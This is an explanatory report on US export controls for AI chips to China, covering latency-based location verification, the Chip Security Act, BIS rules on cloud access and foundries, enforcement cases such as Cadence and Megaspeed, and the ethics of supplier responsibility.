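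DeepSeek has begun to fit its models to future Chinese chips. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it said it had chosen the model's 8-bit number format for the next generation of those chips. If developers and chipmakers keep coordinating like this, moving a Chinese model back to Nvidia will eventually take work too.

### Finding a chip by the speed of its reply

Export licences specify where chips may go, but until recently neither Nvidia nor BIS had a routine way to check that they stayed there. The researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them on to China.

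Satellite navigation is no help, because smugglers can fake the signals and the real ones often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures delay:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware, which proves its identity, and sends it back.
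3. The server measures the time between sending and receiving.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply that takes t seconds therefore puts the chip within

d = 300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

of the server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is over 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that fast is not in mainland China. In practice it must be closer still, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables do not run straight.

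A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The random number stops him from preparing the answer in advance, and relaying the message through a computer in Singapore doesn't help, since it still has to go to China and back. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip isn't far away. A slow reply shows almost nothing about location, because an answer that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line.

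The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under a millisecond to prove that it was in Vietnam, and signing the message may take longer than that. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are too close together to be distinguished this way.

The weak point of location checks is the chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A smuggler could load it onto a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer the checks promptly while the chip worked in China. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake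 the location of many thousands of chips. That is a good argument if each key takes separate laboratory work to extract, but it would fail if a single flaw in Nvidia's software exposed all the keys.

Chips that don't respond are a bigger practical problem. They may be in a warehouse, broken, or running in China without an internet connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests using response delay as a first check and following up anomalies with video tours or inspections. Video tours cost less than visits but are easier to fake, now that AI can generate a convincing feed. Someone also needs to keep a register of where each chip should be, or no one will notice when one stops responding.

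IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A location check shows where a chip is, not who is using it. An H100 in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company or a PLA contractor were renting it. The check also works best against large clusters, which have to stay in one place and are hard to hide. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Someone who buys sixteen for a military laboratory can keep them offline, and the loss of sixteen chips from a legal shipment may look like ordinary breakage. Location verification therefore suits the decisive-AI version of the argument for controls, which concerns millions of chips, much better than the direct-use version.

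### Meters, licences and remote disabling

Some proposals would let a government limit what a chip does after the sale. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from booting. The bill he now co-sponsors omits this measure. He plans to propose it again in 2027, requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language report based on MIT Technology Review.

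*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. One is a meter that counts a chip's operations against a signed allowance issued by a regulator. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²¹ in a month. If the regulator issued an allowance of that size, the chip would stop when the allowance ran out unless the owner obtained another.

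Engineers have proposed three ways to build the meter. The first spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence and can shut off part of the circuit. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they take up about half a per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but all of them are exposed on the chip's surface. The second puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and the outside world. This is easier to protect, but the security depends on a single part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The third reuses the counters already in H100s. It is the cheapest and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because Nvidia built those counters for finding bugs and people can access them through the firmware.

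None of these mechanisms is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. By then China may be making many more of its own chips, which would not include the American mechanisms.

A less intrusive option is to limit links again, but only those that connect a group of chips to the outside. Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to anything else. The slow connection could carry a model's answers, which are short, but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing the owner's code. DeepSeek's success with slower links suggests that it would have to be very tight.

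Remote disabling creates a danger that location checks don't, because whoever holds the signing key can turn off the chips. A thief or hostile government that obtained the key could shut down hospitals and banks in every country that bought the chips. Critics of location checks often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device from 1993 for which the US government would have held spare keys. A researcher found a way around its safeguards within about a year, and the plan collapsed. The comparison is a strong argument against a kill switch but a weak one against a delay check, because a delay check reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the work it does.

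### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring the idea. At the end of the month, before any of this became law, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carries a Reuters report, the American calls for location verification led to the summons.

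Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later it published a statement under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that such features would give hackers a permanent way in. The company had good reason to say this emphatically in the summer of 2025, because it had just regained permission to sell the H20 and needed Chinese buyers to believe that Washington couldn't switch the chip off.

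Nvidia's public and private positions later seemed to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could meet them, but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but one of its products supports it. In December 2025 the company presented Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and estimates the chips' location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia described the tool as "read-only telemetry" that cannot disable a chip, according to the investor site Parameter.

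On 30 November 2026, with Huang about to testify to Congress on smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and that Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. The company had earlier insisted that it did not put "secret tracking devices" in its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Strictly, the two statements are compatible, because customers know about this software and install it themselves.

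The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of what Nvidia was expected to make in 2026 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that the company has not disclosed what happens to a customer that fails to comply. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A requirement on direct customers might not reach that far, but a check built into every exported chip could, because it does not depend on knowing who sold the chip to whom.

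The bill is less drastic than either side's slogans suggest. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version dated 28 June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Delay checks qualify, but so do regular inspections and, under certain conditions, sworn statements from an American company that controls the chips. A company might therefore comply without location software. The bill covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would not cover the Jetson modules in Russian drones.

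Supporters of the bill overstate one of its protections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch. Read literally, this doesn't stop the department from requiring one under its other powers, which the bill expressly preserves. From the second year, the department must also study stronger mechanisms annually, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and may then make them compulsory. Nvidia's slogan describes something the bill does not order, but its fear of where the bill could lead has some basis.

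Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, raises a commercial objection. In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he likewise expects chip buyers to look for untracked chips. They would have trouble finding any now, because Huawei cannot make enough even for China. The objection will be stronger if foreign supply grows. The June text lets the department waive the requirements if foreign chips become plentiful and the burden on American companies is undue.

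The bill's prospects improved quickly in late 2026. A House committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version with minimal changes. Congress had not yet voted on the final version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

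## What does the law require of engineers, chip suppliers and cloud firms?

The Chip Security Act would add to the duties of companies that export AI chips. American law already applies to others too, such as an engineer who services a machine in Wuhan or a Malaysian data centre that rents out chips it bought years ago.

### Engineers

Since 12 October 2022, a "US person" has needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced ones. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees, companies organised under American law and anyone physically in the United States. The rule binds a Taiwanese engineer at a memory plant in Wuhan only if she holds a green card. Support includes delivering and servicing equipment. BIS explained later that month that support also includes approving a delivery, but not clerical work such as arranging the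 shipment.

Companies reacted within days. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, and the Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them, Gerald Yin, had founded AMEC, which makes etching machines. He stayed at AMEC, and its annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen.

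Changing citizenship in this way is lawful, and it shows a limit of the rule, which depends on people's legal status rather than their knowledge. The October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or a close ally, unless the company has a Chinese majority owner. An American at ASML could then go back to working on Chinese customers' machines, as long as the equipment itself needed no licence. The rule now mainly affects Americans with Chinese employers.

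If an engineer shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the United States, the law also treats this as an export to the colleague's country. Lawyers call it a deemed export, and a conversation or a drawing on a screen is enough. The rule doesn't cover colleagues with green cards or refugee status, published information, or basic research meant for publication. In 2014 Intevac, a California equipment maker, paid $115,000 to settle allegations that included letting a Russian employee see controlled drawings.

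BIS left deemed exports, the sharing of controlled technology with foreign nationals in the United States, out of its new restrictions on AI chips in 2022 and 2023. An American designer could keep developing an accelerator with Chinese colleagues there, as long as nothing in the project fell under an older control. In September 2024 BIS did include deemed exports when it restricted know-how for the next generation of transistors, but it let companies keep sharing this know-how with foreign staff they already employed. American chip companies rely heavily on foreign engineers and would have lost many of them under a strict rule.

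### What a seller has to find out

Many of the duties on firms depend on what they know. In BIS's regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, and BIS can infer knowledge when a person has deliberately avoided the facts, for example by choosing not to ask.

A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks the rules even if it does so by mistake. The civil penalty can reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

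BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", such as a customer that refuses to say what the goods are for or orders equipment that makes no sense for its business. A seller that sees one has to resolve the doubt or stop the sale. In May 2025 BIS added signs specific to AI chips, such as a buyer that first appeared after the October 2022 rule, or a data centre that can't show it has the power and cooling to run what it ordered. Power is a good test because a thousand H100s in servers draw about 1.3 megawatts before any cooling.

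The same guidance told cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer in China would use their computing to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also explained the warning about Huawei by citing American law, which forbids anyone to use or service an item knowing that someone broke the export rules to make or deliver it. BIS said that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably involved such a violation, because Huawei would have needed a licence to have them made with American technology. Its first announcement applied this to use "anywhere in the world", but BIS soon removed the phrase.

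China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped with the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. The United States could therefore penalise a company with data centres in both countries for using Ascend chips, and China could penalise it for refusing to use them. The company's only obvious way to satisfy both governments is to decide on commercial grounds and not record any other reason.

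### Nvidia's partners in China

Some of the warning signs are on public websites. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids from buyers that were on the Entity List or had military ties. It also looked at how Nvidia's partners described themselves. On its website, SinoInfo, a reseller in Beijing, calls itself an "elite partner" of Nvidia and lists two state-owned missile makers, CASIC and CASC, among its partners. The site also displays a letter from an Nvidia executive approving SinoInfo to sell data-centre products, subject to restrictions on destinations, users and uses.

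Shanghai Pusai, another partner, reported having 13 employees in 2024, the year it won an order from a PLA unit for one workstation worth about $12,500. It later advertised servers compatible with A100 and H100 chips, both of which were under export controls at the time.

A third partner, Changkuai, has applied for ten patents since August 2025, all naming the same three people. Those names also appear on patents from Sugon, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. This doesn't prove that Sugon controls Changkuai, but a seller who checks only company names against a list will miss this kind of connection, and even a check of share ownership might not reveal it.

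The contracts The Wire China found were small, averaging about $250,000, and none of the records proves a violation, partly because some of the sales would have been legal. An American exporter shipping anything to a university on the Entity List should expect "license required, license denied", as the export lawyer Kevin Wolf put it. But a company inside China may sell such a university some Nvidia products if they are made outside the United States, fall below the technical limits and contain few controlled parts. Analysts at CSET estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products could be sold in China without a licence.

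Shandong Yiran says it has signed agreements with Nvidia not to sell to blacklisted customers. Those agreements are useful only if somebody checks compliance, and Nvidia did not answer The Wire China's questions about how it vets its partners or say whether it knew about these bids. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, thinks Nvidia should do more. He seems right, at least about SinoInfo, since anyone who opened its website could have seen the missile makers.

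### Foundries and their customers' designs

A chip factory has a different problem because it makes other companies' designs. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million matching dies.

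That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories and for the companies that package and test chips. A factory must assume that any processor made at about 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. One way is to deal with a designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorised. Another is to have a trusted packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Most phone processors are below that limit, while an H100 has 80 billion.

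The transistor test is well designed because the packager can estimate the transistor count from the chip's size without having to trust the customer. The count applies to the finished package, and it matters who does the packaging, because a designer could order small dies and join them later.

In November 2026 BIS closed some of these routes, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers outside Taiwan and certain allied countries can't qualify as authorised, which excludes Israeli ones. Designers that can't qualify face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel is a close American partner with many chip designers, so the rule also affects companies that have nothing to do with China.

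### The rule of November 2026

The rest of that rule concerns data centres. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on rented American chips. Readers may not find "artificial intelligence" in the text, because an executive order has replaced the term with "Super Intelligence". The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

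Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is in one of those countries. "Large" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 H100s or H200s. It is also a little over 200 B300s.

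For a data centre in Frankfurt that wants to serve a Chinese company, the duties run roughly as follows.

- Before the sale, the chip supplier must get and keep records of how the centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the centre won't provide enough information, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.
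- The supplier must also tell the centre that it will need permission if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, as The National Law Review explains.
- If the centre does start, its owner or operator needs a licence, even for chips that have been in its racks for years.
- If it was already serving such customers when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

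BIS will judge applications case by case. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, because the capacity of linked data centres that work as a unit is added together. It also can't claim that the American chips are only a minor part of a foreign-made server, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

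A second requirement now makes a licence necessary for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with an American parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. An Amazon data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs, although both need permission to serve large Chinese customers. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party has prior approval. BIS says it may add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other measures against those that tolerate evasion.

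The data-centre requirement, though not the five-country one, exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which videos or products a customer sees. BIS says these don't pose the same threat, and the exemption makes compliance much easier for online retailers and social media companies. But the same chips can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, and many cloud companies deliberately avoid checking.

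### What the limit catches

The threshold suits the stated aim of stopping frontier training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 750 H100s would need more than 50 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. They could, however, repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in about four months:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds.

A Chinese company could also apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Chips split up this way would be useless for one very large training run but adequate for research experiments or for serving a finished model to users.

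The rule does much less about the direct military uses BIS cites, such as weapons design and cyber-espionage. Sixteen H100s, the number a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025, are about 2 per cent of the limit. Separate rules bar American companies from supporting Chinese military intelligence, and the Entity List still restricts shipments, but a foreign cloud company serving a small PLA customer hidden behind a shell company would stay far below the new threshold. The rule makes most sense under the decisive-AI argument for controls.

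Its words "direct or indirect" make it hard to comply with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may need to find out about their customers' customers, and that their existing contracts may give them no right to ask. For example, a Singaporean reseller that rents 2,000 chips can refuse to say who uses them. The data centre must then choose between losing a customer and risking its supply of chips.

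### Was renting already illegal?

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, but it also now interprets an existing one broadly. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to send AI chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to The National Law Review, BIS now says that this phrase always covered chips whose computing power went to a Chinese company, and that years of rentals were therefore violations.

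The claim has some logic where a data centre bought its chips for one Chinese customer and reserved them for it from the start, because the chips were then "for" that company in a fairly ordinary sense. It is hard to accept for a general cloud service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had itself advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing. As WilmerHale points out, it had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act to give it power over such services, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that they did not have to stop using their chips. Morrison Foerster calls the new assertions "significant but contestable".

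A criminal case over old rentals would be difficult because prosecutors would have to show that the company knew it was breaking the law. The government doesn't have to show this to impose civil penalties, and it generally has five years to bring them, so it could still penalize rentals made since late 2023. Companies may not get a quick answer from a court, because in 2018 Congress exempted BIS's export decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. A judge might hear the argument only when somebody contests a penalty.

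Most of the published reaction from industry comes from law firms, which stand to gain work from complicated rules. They agree that the American rule is a major expansion, and they have urged data centres to review their Chinese customers at once. Governments in the region had already begun to tighten their own rules. Malaysia has required a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since July 2025, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. Malaysia's trade minister said just before the American rule came out that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

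A source at a leading Chinese AI laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers feared a US ban on Chinese open models, Singh reports. Earlier in 2026, when The Wire China asked about Nvidia's partners, the Chinese embassy in Washington had said that America used national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies unfairly.

### Penalties and prosecutions

| Case | What the company or person did, or is accused of | How far it got |
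|---|---|---|
| Cadence, a maker of chip-design software | Sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology | Agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay about $140 million |
| Hao Global, a company in Texas, and its owner | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Supermicro's co-founder and two others | Accused of conspiring to divert AI servers to China | Charged in March 2026 |
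| TSMC | Made dies that ended up in Huawei's chips | Under investigation in April 2025, when Reuters reported a possible penalty of $1 billion or more |

Only Cadence, Hao Global and Hao Global's owner have admitted a crime. The Supermicro charges are unproven, and the TSMC figure is what unnamed sources said the government might seek.

The Cadence case closely fits the "knowledge" standard. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015, and Cadence's staff in China continued to supply it under another name, Central South CAD Center. One manager told colleagues to use that name in English and the university's real name only in Chinese, because the subject was too sensitive. The sales were worth about $45 million, and Cadence paid roughly three times that in penalties. Penalties of that size are a deterrent, but they came about five years after the last sale, and the university had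 the tools all that time.

Hao Global's scheme was cruder. Prosecutors say people in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of an invented company, then described the goods on shipping papers as ordinary computer parts. The money for the chips came from China.

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors in Manhattan say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and sent some of them on to China. They allege that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors while the real ones were gone. The government did not charge Supermicro itself. If the allegation is true, a supplier's inspectors need to switch the servers on as well as count them.

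### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, serves its Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports, and it says it takes American export law "extremely seriously". There is no public record of a conviction or penalty.

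Nvidia says it looked into earlier allegations about Megaspeed and found no evidence of diversion. According to Observer, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg on 29 October 2026 that Nvidia had counted every GPU deployed there. A careful count would be good evidence that the chips were still in place that day but, like a location check, it can't show who was using them. Since Megaspeed openly serves Chinese companies, who used the chips may matter more for its legal position. If BIS is right about the October 2023 rule, some rentals to those companies could have been violations even if no chip ever moved.

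Investigations are under way in several countries. Malaysia said on 13 November that it was investigating whether Megaspeed or its local affiliate, Speedmatrix, had sent chips on to other countries. Singapore questioned a former Megaspeed executive in 2025 and took away her passport, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. The authorities concluded they had too little evidence of a crime, but suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company.

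The same executive is also the subject of a separate security inquiry. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found that she had a close relationship with Huang and concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. The agencies have not published their evidence, and China's Foreign Ministry called the spying allegations "unsubstantiated". Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November and said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been harmed. President Trump later said that the FBI was looking into the matter. Observer reported that, as of mid-November, neither Huang nor Nvidia was accused of illegal sales.

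American officials have also reportedly disagreed about whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The Commerce Department did not list the company, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has faced criticism for that. Listing a company requires much less proof than convicting it, because officials need only specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe it threatens American security or foreign policy. The decision not to list Megaspeed doesn't clear it, because outsiders who don't know the department's reasons can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the objection was political.

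The disagreement seems to have extended to the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that its own rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim their rules like this, and WilmerHale sees the statement as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

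Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia did not mention the inquiry's subject in its announcement. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair. Five days later, Nvidia disclosed that it had halted Hopper shipments to China and announced a board panel to oversee national security policy and export compliance, CBS News reports.

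Export law doesn't require a company to have such a panel, but an effective compliance programme counts in its favour under BIS's penalty guidelines. The panel has a lot to supervise, since customers headquartered in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. Under the new rule, the company must also keep records of how foreign data centres check customers that have no contract with Nvidia.

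## What do engineers and suppliers owe beyond the law?

TSMC apparently broke no export rule when it made processors for Phytium, a Chinese company whose chips reportedly went into a supercomputer for hypersonic research. Officials can restrict a buyer only after they notice a problem, which may take years. Until then, suppliers and their engineers have to decide for themselves whether to serve that buyer. Philosophers and lawyers usually judge such decisions by whether the harm was foreseeable, how directly the supplier contributed to it, whether the supplier could have prevented it, and whether somebody else would have supplied the product anyway.

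### Four tests of responsibility

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have expected it. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it, so a seller who avoids asking who the buyer is has no excuse. But a company that sells a hundred million chips can foresee that some will end up in weapons without knowing which ones.

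Closeness to a harm depends on how many other people's decisions come between the product and the harm, and on whether the supplier tailored the product to the harmful use. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that someone else's free and informed act normally breaks the causal chain. On this view, the officer who orders a missile strike causes the deaths, not the company that made the missile's clock chip. Christopher Kutz objected in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly take part in a joint project share responsibility for its results, even if their part made no difference. His view applies much more easily to an engineer on a weapons team than to one who designs chips for general sale.

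The test of prevention rests on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This principle, known as "ought implies can", is usually credited to Immanuel Kant. Peter Singer also considered sacrifice when he argued in 1972 that people should prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance.

Replaceability can be put as a formula. If a product would do harm H, and r is the probability that another supplier would deliver an equally good one in time, refusing to sell prevents an expected harm of

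(1 − r) × H.

When r is close to 1, refusal achieves almost nothing. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. According to the formula, he should accept, but Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do.

Jonathan Glover (1975) raised a different problem. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager notices the loss of any one bean, but every villager ends up with no lunch. Suppliers who each make a tiny, replaceable contribution can do serious harm together in the same way.

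### Phytium

The Washington Post reported in April 2021 that a state-owned electronics company, the city of Tianjin and the National Supercomputing Center there had founded Phytium in August 2014 (reposted by University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). The National University of Defense Technology ran the supercomputing centre, and the US Commerce Department put both the university and the centre on the Entity List six months after Phytium's founding. Phytium stayed off the list for another six years. It designed server processors, Alchip in Taiwan handled the last stage of the design, and TSMC made the chips.

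In May 2016 the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC) unveiled a supercomputer that could perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A PLA major general runs CARDC, which had been on the Entity List since 1999. In papers from 2018 and 2019, its scientists said they had used Phytium chips for their calculations. The papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. The Washington Post relied on former officials and analysts, many of them unnamed, for its claim that the chips were used in hypersonic weapons research. The claim is plausible because CARDC is a leading centre of Chinese hypersonic research. Iain Boyd, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado, estimated that developing a hypersonic missile without supercomputers could take a decade.

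Cadence, which supplied design tools, had by far the best information. The university went on the Entity List in February 2015, and that same day Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to it would need licences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The illegal sales went on until September 2020, when Cadence ended them because of the military link. Cadence then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, which it knew or had reason to know was closely linked to the university and shared personnel with it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Cadence stopped supplying Phytium in March 2021 after an internal review, a month before the government listed Phytium.

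Cadence therefore fails the first test badly. It could also have prevented its own contribution, since the university downloaded the software from Cadence's portals. That another supplier would have stepped in is a poor excuse, because the obvious alternative, Synopsys, also needed a licence to supply the university. But Synopsys could generally sell to Phytium until April 2021, and did, so a refusal by Cadence alone to supply Phytium would probably have achieved little.

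TSMC's position is harder to judge. Its spokeswoman said the company was not aware of making any product destined for military use. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip that its chips were not for military use, and told it that its clients were civilians. But Phytium's founders were in a public register, and by 2018 CARDC's papers were public too. An afternoon's research would have raised serious doubts. Yet the American government, which had far better intelligence and had listed one of the founders in 2015, still left Phytium free to buy. TSMC should have asked more questions, but it is hard to blame the company much for not acting before Washington did.

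Mark Li, an analyst at Sanford Bernstein, went further and told the Post that it was "not TSMC's job to be a policeman for the United States". He said a company couldn't explain to shareholders why it had given up lawful business in its biggest market. That is a fair argument against leaving China, but dropping one suspicious customer would have cost much less.

TSMC could certainly have stopped supplying Phytium, because it suspended new orders within about a week of the listing, although it meant to complete earlier ones, as Feng and Pan reported from an unnamed source. Phytium then had to rely on its stock of 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese factories could not yet make in bulk, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. So r was low for the newest chips. But by then a refusal hardly mattered for the existing supercomputers. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers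 Quiet?* cites one unnamed source who said that two much faster Chinese machines were already running in March 2021. Chinese state media had described one of these, Tianhe-3, as powered by Phytium chips. A refusal could have made a large difference, if at all, only several years earlier.

The case would look very different if the part had been cheap and available to anyone. Chinese researchers led by Sun Ximing used one of Nvidia's TX2i modules to control a hypersonic engine, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The module costs a few hundred dollars, needs no export licence and is widely available online. Nvidia can't realistically investigate every buyer of such a product, and it would be unfair to judge the company as if it could.

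How much an engineer could have known depended on the job. A process engineer at TSMC saw a layout and a customer's name, and probably had no reason to think of missiles. The most she could reasonably have done was ask who had checked the customer. Cadence's employees in China knew much more. Some installed equipment on the military university's campus in Changsha, and in March 2016 one wrote a presentation for a sales meeting that explained the American embargo and the suspected nuclear simulations.

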